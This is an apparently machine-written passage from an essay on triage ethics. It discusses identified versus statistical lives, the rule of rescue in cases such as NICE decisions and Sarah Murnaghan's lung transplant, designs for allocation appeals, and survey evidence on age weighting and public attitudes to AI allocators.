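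Francis credits the philosopher Michael Otsuka with a similar point, that a government policy of saving the greater expected number could be in everyone's interests in advance. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare, 2016) defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody, because many acceptable ways of treating individuals can add up to one way of treating a group.

But people's risks are not equal. Someone with an inherited disease might have a 1% chance of becoming the dying patient. The rule of protecting the others would give that person a 1% risk of death, compared with about 0.05% under the rule of saving the known patient. Anyone with more than about a 1-in-2,000 chance of being the dying patient would prefer the hospital to save the known patient. The person with the inherited disease has a much stronger complaint than anyone else, so ex ante contractualism might favor saving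 the known patient even while the board is writing the rule.

The board could avoid this by ignoring what it knows about individuals. Żuradzki describes a view on which fairness requires public officials to choose as if they did not know who anyone was. They would then choose the rule that gives an arbitrary person the best prospects. This seems reasonable for an institution that serves everybody, but it is an extra assumption, and most of the burden falls on people with chronic illnesses. A board that makes this assumption should at least calculate how the rule affects them and ask for their views.

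The same rule may look cruel at the bedside. A doctor can name the child and describe what will happen to her, but can say almost nothing about the patient the system is holding the bed for. On the ex ante view, the child now has the strongest claim, because nobody else faces certain death. A utilitarian would say that her arrival changes nothing, because the board knew that somebody like her would come.

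Whether the board may bind the system in advance depends on whether learning a patient's identity is a good enough reason to abandon the rule. Rüger gives an example in which it isn't. Two vaccines will each fail to protect 1,000 unknown children, probably a different 1,000 for each, and doctors pick a vaccine at random. Before they use it, they learn the names of the children it won't protect. Switching to the other vaccine would help those children at the expense of others whose names nobody knows. Rüger calls switching an unnecessary "second lottery". The case for keeping to an allocation rule is stronger if the rule saves more lives, because dropping it would then increase expected deaths as well as change who dies.

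Zameska objects that a rule that is justifiable on average may still require an act that nobody could justify to the patient in front of them. This matters to contractualists because they care about rules as a way to justify themselves to other people. Zameska's example is endangering a real person for the sake of someone who turns out not to exist, so the objection has little force when other patients will almost certainly need the bed.

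Binding the system therefore seems permissible, with two qualifications. First, new medical facts should still change its decisions. If the child's blood results show that she would benefit more than expected, the system should recalculate, but learning her name should make no difference. Second, the board should decide what to do about patients already waiting when the rule takes effect. They never had the lower risk that justifies the rule, and they resemble people who are already old when an age rule begins. There will usually be few of them, so the hospital could keep them under the old rule with little loss.

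### Patients who are present and patients who are expected

Giving extra weight to identified lives doesn't help in choosing between the 8-year-old and the 68-year-old when both are in the unit, because it would multiply both their survival benefits by the same number. The choice has to be based on age, prognosis or a lottery.

Staff may still know one patient better, perhaps because she has been in the unit for a week or her parents have spoken to a newspaper. Żuradzki argues that a patient's name, face, personal history and similar details are morally irrelevant to a public decision-maker. Zameska likewise says that identification matters when it shows that someone exists, not when it merely makes them more noticeable. A system that ranks patients who are already present therefore does not need names or photographs, and is safer without them.

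The question does matter when a unit considers holding its last bed overnight. Suppose the child's survival benefit is 45 percentage points, as before, and an expected patient would gain 50 points if they arrived. The expected benefit of holding the bed is 50 points multiplied by the chance that the patient arrives. To override the survival baseline and give the child the bed, the hospital would have to multiply her benefit by more than the weight in the last column.

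| Chance that the other patient arrives | Expected benefit of holding the bed | Survival baseline | Weight the child needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | Hold the bed | 1.11 |
| 95% | 0.475 | Hold the bed | 1.06 |
| 90% | 0.450 | Tie | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.350 | Treat the child | None |

Below 90%, the child gets the bed without any extra weight for being identified. The table leaves out the chance that she could still benefit from the bed in the morning if nobody came, which would slightly reduce the harm of holding it. Even so, some of the urge to treat the patient who is present may be a sensible response to uncertainty about who will arrive. A system that reserves beds based on forecasts should account for that uncertainty before anyone considers giving identified lives extra weight.

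If the other patient has exactly a 90% chance of arriving, the case closely resembles the choice between the gun and the box, because the expected losses are equal but only the child certainly exists. Zameska's argument supports giving her the bed, which would not increase expected deaths. If the other patient is certain to arrive, Zameska's reason no longer applies, and giving the child the bed would increase expected deaths by 0.05 each time.

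The expected patient also soon becomes an identified person. If the child takes the bed and the other patient arrives, the staff will have to refuse someone with a name and a family, who could fairly ask why arriving a few hours later should count against them. By contrast, after a successful vaccination campaign, nobody can say who would have died without it. A strong preference for identified lives is therefore particularly hard to defend in intensive care, because it often amounts to a preference for whoever arrives first.

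Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, says that he initially thought the preference for identified victims could have no moral force, but that arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree. That leaves the question of how policy should account for the disagreement. A tie-breaker in favour of the patient who is present would be a modest compromise. Hare and Zameska offer some support for it, and someone who rejects their arguments gives up almost nothing by accepting it. A board that wants to go further could set a small weight, such as 1.05, and publish the largest expected loss of life it could cause. For the child, that is 0.0225 expected lives per decision (0.05 × 0.45), or about two lives per hundred such decisions.

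## Handling rescue appeals for a named patient

After a hospital has settled its allocation rule, a family, a newspaper or a minister may still ask it to make an exception for one patient. These appeals usually rest on the rule of rescue, most of which an ordinary triage rule already covers.

McKie and Richardson were the first to list the features of the rule of rescue, in *The rule of rescue*, and März, Holm and Schlander summarize their list in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (2021). People follow the rule when they disregard what others would lose and help identifiable individuals who face imminent, avoidable death or serious harm, where doing nothing would be shocking. In a hospital, this means that death is close, staff know who the patient is, a remedy exists, and other patients would lose a good deal if it were used.

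The survival baseline already accounts for whether treatment can help, because a patient whom nothing can help has a survival benefit of zero. It can also account for urgency. Suppose that a second intensive-care bed will open in the morning. The 8-year-old would gain 45 percentage points from a bed tonight but only 10 tomorrow, while the 68-year-old would gain 50 tonight and 45 tomorrow. Treating the child first saves an expected 0.90 lives (0.45 + 0.45), and treating her second saves 0.60 (0.50 + 0.10). She should therefore go first, with no departure from the baseline. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe, whom März and colleagues quote, argues that urgency depends on the last moment when help can still work, which may come long before death is near. A triage system therefore needs to estimate how fast each patient's benefit will shrink.

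The loss to other patients is a consequence of a rescue and gives no reason to attempt one. That leaves identifiability as the only part of the rule that a principle of need or urgency does not cover.

The best-known evidence for the rule mixes need with identifiability. In the early 1990s, Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for its public health plan. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) recounts that surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which is usually fatal if untreated, ranked just below caps for damaged teeth, and surgery for appendicitis just below splints for a jaw-joint disorder. An analyst named Hadorn blamed the plan's failure on people's inability to stand by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened. But the list ranked conditions, not named patients, and anyone who thinks saving a life matters more than capping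 a tooth would object to it. The case of Coby Howard, a 7-year-old with leukaemia, is better evidence. He died in 1987 after Oregon refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant, and television coverage caused widespread outrage. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) reports that the legislature still chose to cover more people rather than fund costly procedures for a few.

### Whether institutions should follow the rule

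In 2001 the Oxford medical ethicist Tony Hope examined six reasons for spending more to save identifiable people, and rejected them all. In his example, a preventive drug costs £20,000 per life-year and a rescue treatment costs £50,000, so £1 million buys 50 life-years with the drug or 20 with the rescue. He rejects the argument that rescues are rare enough to afford, because a health service with a fixed budget takes the money from other patients, not from luxuries. He answers the charge that refusing a rescue is callous by saying that it may be just as callous to care less about several deaths because nobody can picture the victims.

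The reason he takes most seriously is that prevention gives each person only a tiny reduction in risk, which most people would give up to save someone's life. He answers with the example of a trapped miner. If 1,000 people join the rescue party, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If a million join, each has a 1-in-20,000 chance. Every volunteer would prefer the larger party, but about 50 of its members would die to save one man. A health authority that pays extra for rescues in effect enrolls patients in such a party without asking them. This seems a good answer to anyone who looks only at individual risks.

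Rulli and Millum call the rule of rescue "indefensible". They conclude that calling a person identifiable means only that the person's need is easy to notice, which is a fact about the observer's psychology. They reject two other meanings. Identifiability can't mean knowing who someone is, since a passer-by should save a drowning stranger. It also can't mean being close by and easy to single out, because that is true of the beggars whom visitors to Calcutta soon learn to walk past.

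They would replace the rule with an institutional duty of easy rescue. A hospital or health service would give some priority to people in great need, but only up to a cost threshold, because it also has obligations to everyone else it serves. They do not say where the threshold should be. They also defend a separate professional duty, which allows doctors to favour their own patients within limits. If both duties exist, the child's doctor may properly plead for her, but someone else should decide whether to grant the appeal.

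Sinclair also rejects identifiability as a reason to favour a patient. In England, hospital consultants can ask a panel to fund treatment for an unusual patient. In Sinclair's example, the panel pays for one patient's drug, and a week later new standard criteria deny it to a clinically identical patient. Officials could hardly justify the difference by saying that they had met the first patient and not the second.

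But Sinclair thinks that such strong intuitions must have some basis, and suggests two possibilities. People who need rescuing often face an early death, which is a fair-innings reason to help them. Death is also often sudden, leaving them no time to settle their affairs, say goodbye or make sense of their lives. Sinclair would therefore give nine extra weeks to 40-year-olds who have just learned that they are dying rather than ten weeks to 40-year-olds who have known for 20 years.

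The second reason may have some force in decisions about cancer drugs. It is less useful in intensive care, where many patients on both sides of a choice have had little warning and some are unconscious. It also gives a toddler no claim, since she cannot put her affairs in order. Both reasons apply equally to patients nobody has heard of, so neither supports an exception for a patient whose case is in the newspaper.

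The remaining defence is utilitarian. McKie and Richardson suggest that rescues reassure people that they live in a community that values life, and that this reassurance could outweigh the loss. They add that fairness still counts against favouring someone for being identifiable. An earlier version of *The rule of rescue*, from 2000, makes the defence depend on how the demand for rescue arose, because ignoring anonymous patients is more objectionable when media coverage has contrived that demand. A hospital would find this hard to judge at the time. People may also lose the reassurance if a report shows who went without.

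### How NICE refuses the rule and comes close to applying it

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It put the question to its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records that 21 of the 27 members wanted to allow for exceptional cases and six wanted none. The majority proposed limits based on factors such as whether the treatment would prevent immediate death, offer a good chance of longer life, or set a precedent for other groups.

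NICE overruled them two years later. According to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*, NICE reasoned that other people might then go without care they needed. Peter Littlejohn, NICE's clinical and public health director, said that the general guidance already left room for exceptional cases. The British Medical Association objected to losing flexibility in extreme cases. NICE has kept its position. Its *Our principles* states that NICE "cannot apply" the rule, because its calculations include people "who are not known and not represented".

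Yet NICE has treated very rare diseases differently since 2013, when it set up a programme for highly specialised drugs. As of 2021, it normally accepted drugs costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, but in this programme it accepted £100,000, and up to £300,000 for the largest health gains. Researchers have estimated that the health service produces a QALY elsewhere for every £5,000 to £15,000 it spends. At those rates, when it spends £100,000 to gain one QALY, other patients lose about 7 to 20. By 2021 the programme had appraised 13 drugs and recommended all of them. The most common disease they treated affected about 250 people in Britain, and NICE expected one drug to treat a single patient a year.

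The programme therefore has much the same result as the rule of rescue, because a few very ill people receive treatment and much less is left for many unknown ones. It is fairer in one respect. A patient qualifies by having the disease, so the next person with the same diagnosis gets the same drug without a campaign. But committees hear from patients and carers, who in a tiny group are a large share of those who could benefit, and this probably has some effect. NICE cites the vulnerability of small groups and the difficulty manufacturers have in earning a return. Those reasons might justify some premium, but they don't explain one this large.

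Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, recommend almost the opposite. They would allow exceptional departures for identified individuals in clinical decisions, but not exemptions for whole groups.

When one body firmly refuses an appeal, the pressure can also shift to another. In 2005, before NICE had overruled its council, local health officials in Stoke declined to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for one patient. Sinclair recounts that the officials reversed their decision after the health secretary questioned it, and that others then followed. More recently, according to *NICE's new methods*, the health service set aside NICE's decision on a cystic fibrosis treatment after pressure from patients and politicians, and negotiated a confidential discount.

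### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

In 2013 a campaign for one child changed how the United States allocates lungs. Sarah Murnaghan was 10, had end-stage cystic fibrosis, and had spent three months in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Since 2005, a score based on urgency and likely benefit had ranked patients aged 12 and over. Its designers had left out younger children because too few of them had received lungs to provide enough data. Children under 12 had priority for lungs from donors of their own age, but could receive lungs from an adult donor only after the adults and teenagers in the region had turned them down, even if the child was sicker. Sarah had been on the children's list since 2011, but her parents learned of this rule only weeks before they sued, according to Courthouse News.

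*US girl gets lung transplant after political firestorm* (Sheridan, 2013) reports that Sarah's family gave interviews to cable news networks and pleaded with the government. Their petition gathered 373,276 supporters, according to the family's fundraising page. On 5 June, Judge Michael Baylson ordered an exception for Sarah for at least ten days. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that the transplant network was to discuss the rule on 10 June, and that it would be a tragedy if she died just before a change that would have made her eligible. Her doctor had also testified that the rule was "arbitrary" for children like her, who now did about as well with adult lungs as adults did. The family of 11-year-old Javier Acosta won a similar order the same week.

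On 10 June the network's executive committee kept the rule but allowed exceptions. According to *Summary of actions taken at June 10, 2013, OPTN/UNOS Executive Committee Meeting* (Alcorn, 2013), a hospital could ask a national lung review board to rank a child under 12 among the adolescents, while she kept her priority for young children's lungs. The board had seven days to decide. If it refused, the hospital could appeal, or could override the refusal and account for that decision later. If it approved, the network gave the child a second registration with a false date of birth, so that the software would treat her as an adolescent. This may have been the quickest fix, but it is a poor model for a triage system, because anyone who later audited or retrained the software on those records would be using data about an adolescent who did not exist.

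Sarah received lobes from adult lungs on 12 June. That transplant failed, and she had a second. A year later she was breathing on her own.

The fate of the patients who might otherwise have received those lungs is unknown. Scott Halpern of the University of Pennsylvania guessed that each adult lung given to a child under 12 would deprive someone else, "probably a child who is 13 or 14", according to CHIBE's *Changing the Lung Transplant Waitlist Rule* (2013). According to a Newswise release, he also wanted the network to simulate alternative age rules before adopting one.

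The overall effect was small, at least in the first year. UNOS's *Proposal for Adolescent Classification Exception for Pediatric Lung Candidates* (2014) reports that the board approved exceptions for 12 of the 49 children under 12 who had been actively waiting. Seven received transplants, but five of those received lungs from donors under 12, for which they already had priority. Only two received lungs from older donors, one an adult and one an adolescent. Sarah may well have been the recipient of the adult lungs. Three of the 12 children died waiting, and another became too ill for a transplant.

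These numbers are too small to show whether the old rule was unfair. Relias Media's *Ethics of judicial intervention in transplant decisions* reports that the executive committee thought it lacked the data to change the policy for everyone. A registry analysis found no significant disadvantage for children aged 6 to 11, but a commentary on Living Donors Online notes that different listing practices probably hid some of their deaths.

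The network made the exception permanent in June 2014. Of the 6,417 individuals who commented, 6,363 were in favour and 18 opposed. Seventeen of the 19 committees the network consulted expressed no view. Because the individual comments followed such a large petition, they probably reflect who had heard of Sarah more than what the public would choose. The few critics pointed out that a child with an exception could draw on two pools of donors, while a teenager could not ask for priority for young children's lungs.

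Ladin and Hanto (2013) argue in *Rationing Lung Transplants* that legal appeals of this kind worsen inequity, undermine public trust and set a precedent for more litigation. In November 2017, another lawsuit, in New York, led to an emergency change in national lung allocation, which replaced local donor areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, according to *Unintended consequences of changes to lung allocation policy*.

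Still, the Murnaghans had a better case than a pure appeal to rescue. They complained that the rule ignored medical urgency for a whole class of patients, and that complaint would have been equally valid if nobody had known Sarah's name. The judge's order helped one child, while the committee's change was open to every child in her position. The campaign helped mainly by getting the complaint heard, and a network with a working complaints process might have heard it years earlier.

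### What the UK liver appeals panel shows

Since January 2011, Britain has had a formal appeals route for liver patients who do not meet the criteria for joining the transplant waiting list. The patient's transplant centre appeals to a national panel, on which each of the seven centres has one vote. The appealing centre may not vote, and an appeal succeeds with four votes in favour. For children, the other two paediatric centres decide. The panel looks for a better-than-even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. It also requires either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year, or a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. The panel answers ordinary appeals within five working days, and the centres must respond to the most urgent within 12 hours.

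From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, including all 10 for children. It declined 19, and centres withdrew two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Of those 95, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for adults having a planned first transplant for standard reasons are about 95% and 83%.

The panel considers prognosis and need, and fame doesn't help a patient's case, so it isn't applying the rule of rescue. Its results are at least as good evidence of gaps in the original criteria as of good rescue decisions. If the criteria had picked out everyone likely to do well, the patients they excluded should have done worse than average. Appeals for certain conditions, such as some metabolic diseases, also succeeded repeatedly. When that happens, the condition probably belongs in the standard criteria, so that patients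 don't need a doctor willing to appeal.

The survival figures don't prove either reading. The panel chose the most promising of the excluded patients, so their success is weak evidence of how the others would have done. The adults who received transplants were also fairly young, with a median age of 39 at listing, and nobody compared them with similar patients on the ordinary list. Some recipients might have lived for years without a transplant, so the figures don't measure how much longer transplants helped patients live. The records also don't show who would otherwise have received those 95 livers.

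The panel also decides only who may join the list, and the usual rules apply to patients once they are on it. The panel could not have helped Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old who had no way to appeal against her Transplant Benefit Score. A triage system needs appeals against both eligibility decisions and scores, because a wrong score can exclude a patient as effectively as a wrong criterion.

### Three designs for exceptions

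A board could allow no exceptions, which would treat everyone alike and give campaigners nothing to ask for, but would also leave the model's mistakes in place. Mistakes like the under-12 rule arise because designers tend to leave out the patients for whom they have the least data. The Stoke case suggests that determined families would turn to ministers or the courts anyway, where nobody has to consider the other patients.

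A second design allows appeals only on medical facts that the model lacks. Suppose the child's doctor reports a test result that the system has no field for, and a reviewer agrees that it raises her survival benefit from 45 points to 55. This puts her above the 68-year-old, who has 50, so she gets the bed under the survival baseline. A petition with 300,000 signatures would leave her benefit at 45, and she would not get the bed. Reviewers can work from a file without a name or photograph, and the system should label the change as a correction and keep the original data.

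Appeals of this kind are biased because doctors appeal when a score is too low and rarely when it is too high. If the reviewer rechecks the child's file but not the 68-year-old's, the child may get the bed through the extra attention alone, so the reviewer should check both. Seven days, or even 12 hours, is far too long when two patients need a bed now. An intensive-care unit would need a senior doctor on call who is treating neither patient, and a committee to review the decisions afterwards.

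The third design gives someone discretion to set the result aside for any reason that seems good enough. This is attractive because no list of grounds can foresee everything. But the second design can handle unforeseen medical facts, so discretion mostly adds the freedom to respond to everything else, including publicity. Families do not have equal access to this discretion. They have to learn that a rule exists, understand why it hurts their child, and find a lawyer or reporter willing to help. Bioethics Today's *Lung Transplants and the Bandwagon Bioethics* mentions several other children in Sarah's hospital in the same predicament, and raises the question of parents without the education or money to fight. Quartz's *There's nothing rational about deciding who lives and who dies* reports that the chair of the transplant network's ethics committee made the same complaint about lawsuits,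 saying that "access to the courts is not equal".

An impartial reviewer does not remove this bias. Suppose that 1,000 patients from rich districts and 1,000 from poor ones have equally good grounds for an exception, but 10% of the first group appeal and only 2% of the second. A panel that approves 86% of all appeals, as the liver panel did, would grant 86 exceptions to patients from the rich districts and about 17 to those from the poor ones. The second design has this problem too, though software can reduce it by sending cases for review without an appeal. It could flag every patient whose condition was rare in the model's training data or whose test results fall outside the range of that data.

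The second design, with automatic referral, therefore seems the best of the three. When a minister calls about a named patient, staff can ask what medical fact the system has missed. If there is one, they should review it and look for other patients it applies to. If the complaint is about the rule, it should go to the board, and any change should cover everyone in the same position from the same day. Meredith's case might have raised both issues. If her genetic conditions made waiting more dangerous than her liver score indicated, a reviewer could have corrected the score. But the five-year cap was a general rule that held down younger patients' scores, and lifting it for her alone would have moved her ahead of others with the same complaint whose cases had not reached a newspaper.

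## Using evidence on public attitudes

A board that rejects a campaign for one patient may still want to know what the public thinks of its general rule. Surveys provide a good deal of evidence on this, especially about age. But few measure how much survival people would give up to satisfy a preference, and a board needs that figure to set an age weight.

### What people say about age and children

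The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide who dies when a self-driving car cannot stop in time. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) reports that the game collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) found that sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. The characters that players spared most often included a baby in a pushchair, a girl and a boy. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a largely Latin American group. A hospital in Tokyo therefore has little reason to adopt an age weight based on answers from Bogotá.

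The players were volunteers, so they do not represent their countries' populations. Every death in the game was also certain, so the results cannot show whether someone who spares a child over a pensioner would still do so if the pensioner had a better chance of survival.

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed 3,000 American households about trade-offs between saving younger and older people. The median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving seven 60-year-olds. If everyone lived to 80, remaining years alone would justify a ratio of three to one (60 years against 20). If a hospital gave a 20-year-old's survival seven times the weight of a 60-year-old's, a 20-year-old whose chance of survival would rise by 8 percentage points with a bed would get it ahead of a 60-year-old whose chance would rise by 50. The hospital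 would then save 0.42 fewer lives on average. Respondents may not have wanted that, because the survey asked about public programmes that save groups of people.

During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people about allocating ventilators, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021). Older participants tended to oppose favouring younger patients, but this reversed when they were asked which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were young or old. Some of the disagreement about age may therefore come from self-interest. However, the exercise resembles Daniels's prudent planner and has the same weakness for people who are already old.

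Antommaria and Kaziny cite a 2010 poll for the American Academy of Pediatrics in which a majority agreed that children should have priority over adults if resources were severely limited. This conflicts with the complete lives system, which ranks young adults above infants. The poll does not show that people value children's lives more, a claim that divided the Hungarian respondents. A board that wants to know the public's views on priority should ask about them directly, rather than ask whose lives are more valuable.

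Professionals sometimes agree with the public. About two-thirds of the American ECMO directors also favoured priority for children. The public differs more clearly from the bodies that write rules. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in unavoidable car accidents, contrary to what most Moral Machine players chose. NICE likewise overruled its Citizens Council on the rule of rescue. Unlike survey respondents, these bodies have to justify their rules to the people who lose under them.

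### What experiments on identified victims found

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group in equal need described by statistics. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible causes on 127 people, most of them students. Personal details made no significant difference. One pair of scenarios described a road accident in which the victim was either anonymous or a young secretary on her way to visit her parents. Of 85 people who rated both scenarios, 64 thought the two rescues equally important, 13 put the anonymous victim first and 8 put the secretary first.

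The share of the endangered group that could be saved had a much larger effect. About half the participants thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange than 25 of the 50,000 who die on roads nationwide. The result was the same when other participants saw the two programmes side by side and could tell that each saved 25 lives. On this explanation, a dying patient attracts so much concern because she is the only member of the endangered group, so saving her saves the whole group.

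Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that the proportion of a group at risk should guide policy in general, because anyone can define the group differently. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population causes as many deaths as one that kills a tenth of the whole population. Similarly, a hospital could describe tomorrow's patient as one of 10,000 local residents or as one of two people likely to arrive overnight, and people would probably feel more sympathy on hearing the second description.

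Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether teaching people about the effect would remove it. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and others saw a photograph and description of one girl. Half of each group first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

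| Average gift, out of $5 | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson cut giving to the girl by about half and had no significant effect on giving in response to statistics. Some people might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving too much to individuals, so Small and colleagues ran a second study to check. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a hospital that explains why it won't favour its best-known patient could reduce sympathy for her without increasing it for the others.

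Later evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Psychologists often report effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In this experiment, the girl drew 91 cents more on average across people with and without the lesson, and the standard deviation was about $1.90, so d was about 0.5. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016), a meta-analysis, found a d of about 0.10 for a single victim, which would be about 19 cents here. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the experiment with methods and analysis registered in advance, and found no effect.

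Jessica McClure's case does not contradict these results. It is famous because the appeal succeeded, and hardly anyone remembers the appeals that raised nothing.

Even a large effect on donations would be weak evidence about triage. Donors spend their own money, and nobody loses a hospital bed because of their choice. What moves them to give may also differ from what they would defend as fair. The majority view on NICE's Citizens Council is better evidence that people endorse some form of rescue, because the members had discussed the question as policy. But the council was small, and much of what the majority wanted to allow for, such as an immediate threat of death, doesn't depend on knowing who the patient is.

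### Turning answers into weights

Researchers have built survey answers into an allocation algorithm, though only in simulation. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to break the ties.

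They began by asking 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy should consider and which it should ignore. Eighty answers named age as something to consider and ten as something to ignore, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight invented patients. The patients were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Respondents chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the otherwise identical 70-year-old in 56.1%.

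A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converted these choices into a score p for each patient, so that

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The 30-year-old scored 1 and the 70-year-old 0.07, so the model predicts that about 93% of people would choose the younger one. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. It would therefore never choose transplants for two higher-scoring patients over a three-way swap.

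In simulations of five years of matching, the original and modified programs each matched about 62% of the patients. But the modified program matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest. The change mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. A tie-breaker can therefore leave the number of transplants almost unchanged and still have a large effect on who gets one.

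When Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, their results barely changed. But the exact scores would matter a great deal if a hospital used them as age weights. If it gave a 30-year-old a weight of 1 and a 70-year-old a weight of 0.07, it would give a bed to a 30-year-old whose chance of survival would rise by 4 percentage points over a 70-year-old whose chance would rise by 50.

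That would misread the survey, because the scores depend on how many people prefer a patient and barely reflect how strong those preferences are. If all 289 respondents had chosen the 30-year-old every time, the estimated ratio would have grown without limit, even if each of them would have chosen the other patient for a one-point difference in survival. Freedman and colleagues did not ask respondents to weigh different numbers of patients, so they used the scores only to break ties. They also advise against using these scores in a real exchange, and say patients, donors and medical staff should help set them.

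### Unstable answers and indecision

People sometimes change their answers when they face the same choice again. In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, participants in the larger study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In controversial cases, participants across both studies departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. These departures were probably not slips, because the larger study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

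Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that answers changed at similar rates, from 6% to 20%, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers changed most when each patient had some advantages over the other, which is the kind of case where an age weight matters.

Random changes in people's answers can make a majority look smaller in a survey without reversing it. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the younger patient, and that each person gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. The survey would then show 64% for the younger patient (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15).

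Genuine changes of mind are harder to deal with. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others varied with no clear pattern. They ask whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. The later answer seems better if the person can explain what changed; otherwise, an average of the two seems better. Either way, researchers have to ask more than once and record people's reasons, which most preference surveys do not do.

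Some people would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave 15 kidney choices to two groups. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also ask for a coin toss. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later gave language models the same option. The second group asked for a coin toss in 30% of their answers. If those people were indifferent, dividing the coin-toss answers equally between the two patients should reproduce the first group's result, but it gives the more popular patient 77% of the second group's answers, compared with 83% in the first group.

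Forced choices can also make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could toss a coin did so. The same could easily happen with a 40-year-old and a 42-year-old. The survey would show near-unanimous support for the younger patient, even though most respondents would have preferred a coin toss. The Bradley–Terry model would then turn that support into a very large ratio.

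### Asking about results instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare the overall results of two heart-allocation systems rather than pairs of patients. In one example, the second system gains more life-years per donor heart than the first (10.4 compared with 9.7) but gives transplants to a smaller share of patients from deprived areas (57% compared with 63%). Respondents can also answer that the choice is too close to call.

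Twenty-six people from academic communities answered about 40 such questions each. On average, they gave 37% of the total weight to life-years gained, 28% to survival on the waiting list and 9% to transplants for patients from deprived areas. When Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more questions, the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers.

They then designed an allocation policy around the average weights and tested it on American records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American rules. A policy that simply gave each heart to the patient with the most life-years to gain achieved 92%, so the respondents' other values added little to the total score, though they made a difference to some patients. The share of patients from deprived areas who received a heart rose from 60.8% to 66.2%.

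None of the six results that respondents compared concerned age, although the weight on life-years would tend to favour younger patients. A board could add one that does, such as the number of children who die waiting. Comparing results suits decisions about departures better than choosing between two patients does, because respondents see what they would lose elsewhere. However, the respondents were 26 academics, so their answers are a test of the method and almost no evidence of public opinion.

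Any method also has to combine the views of people who disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents want no age weighting (a weight of 1) and the other 40 want a weight of 3. The mean is 1.8, which nobody chose. The median is 1, so the answers of the 40 have no effect on it. Nowak warns that a single model fitted to many cultures could return a rule that none of them holds. His own model keeps several sets of weights, but he has so far trained it only on invented respondents. A board should at least look at the spread of answers before it adopts an average.

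### Attitudes to AI as the allocator

People may accept a committee's rule but object to software that applies it. For *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 UK adults and found that 69.2% considered AI acceptable for allocating livers, compared with 84.3% for medicine in general. Both figures may have been higher because the survey did not offer a human decision-maker as the alternative. Earlier studies found that people generally prefer humans to make medical and moral decisions.

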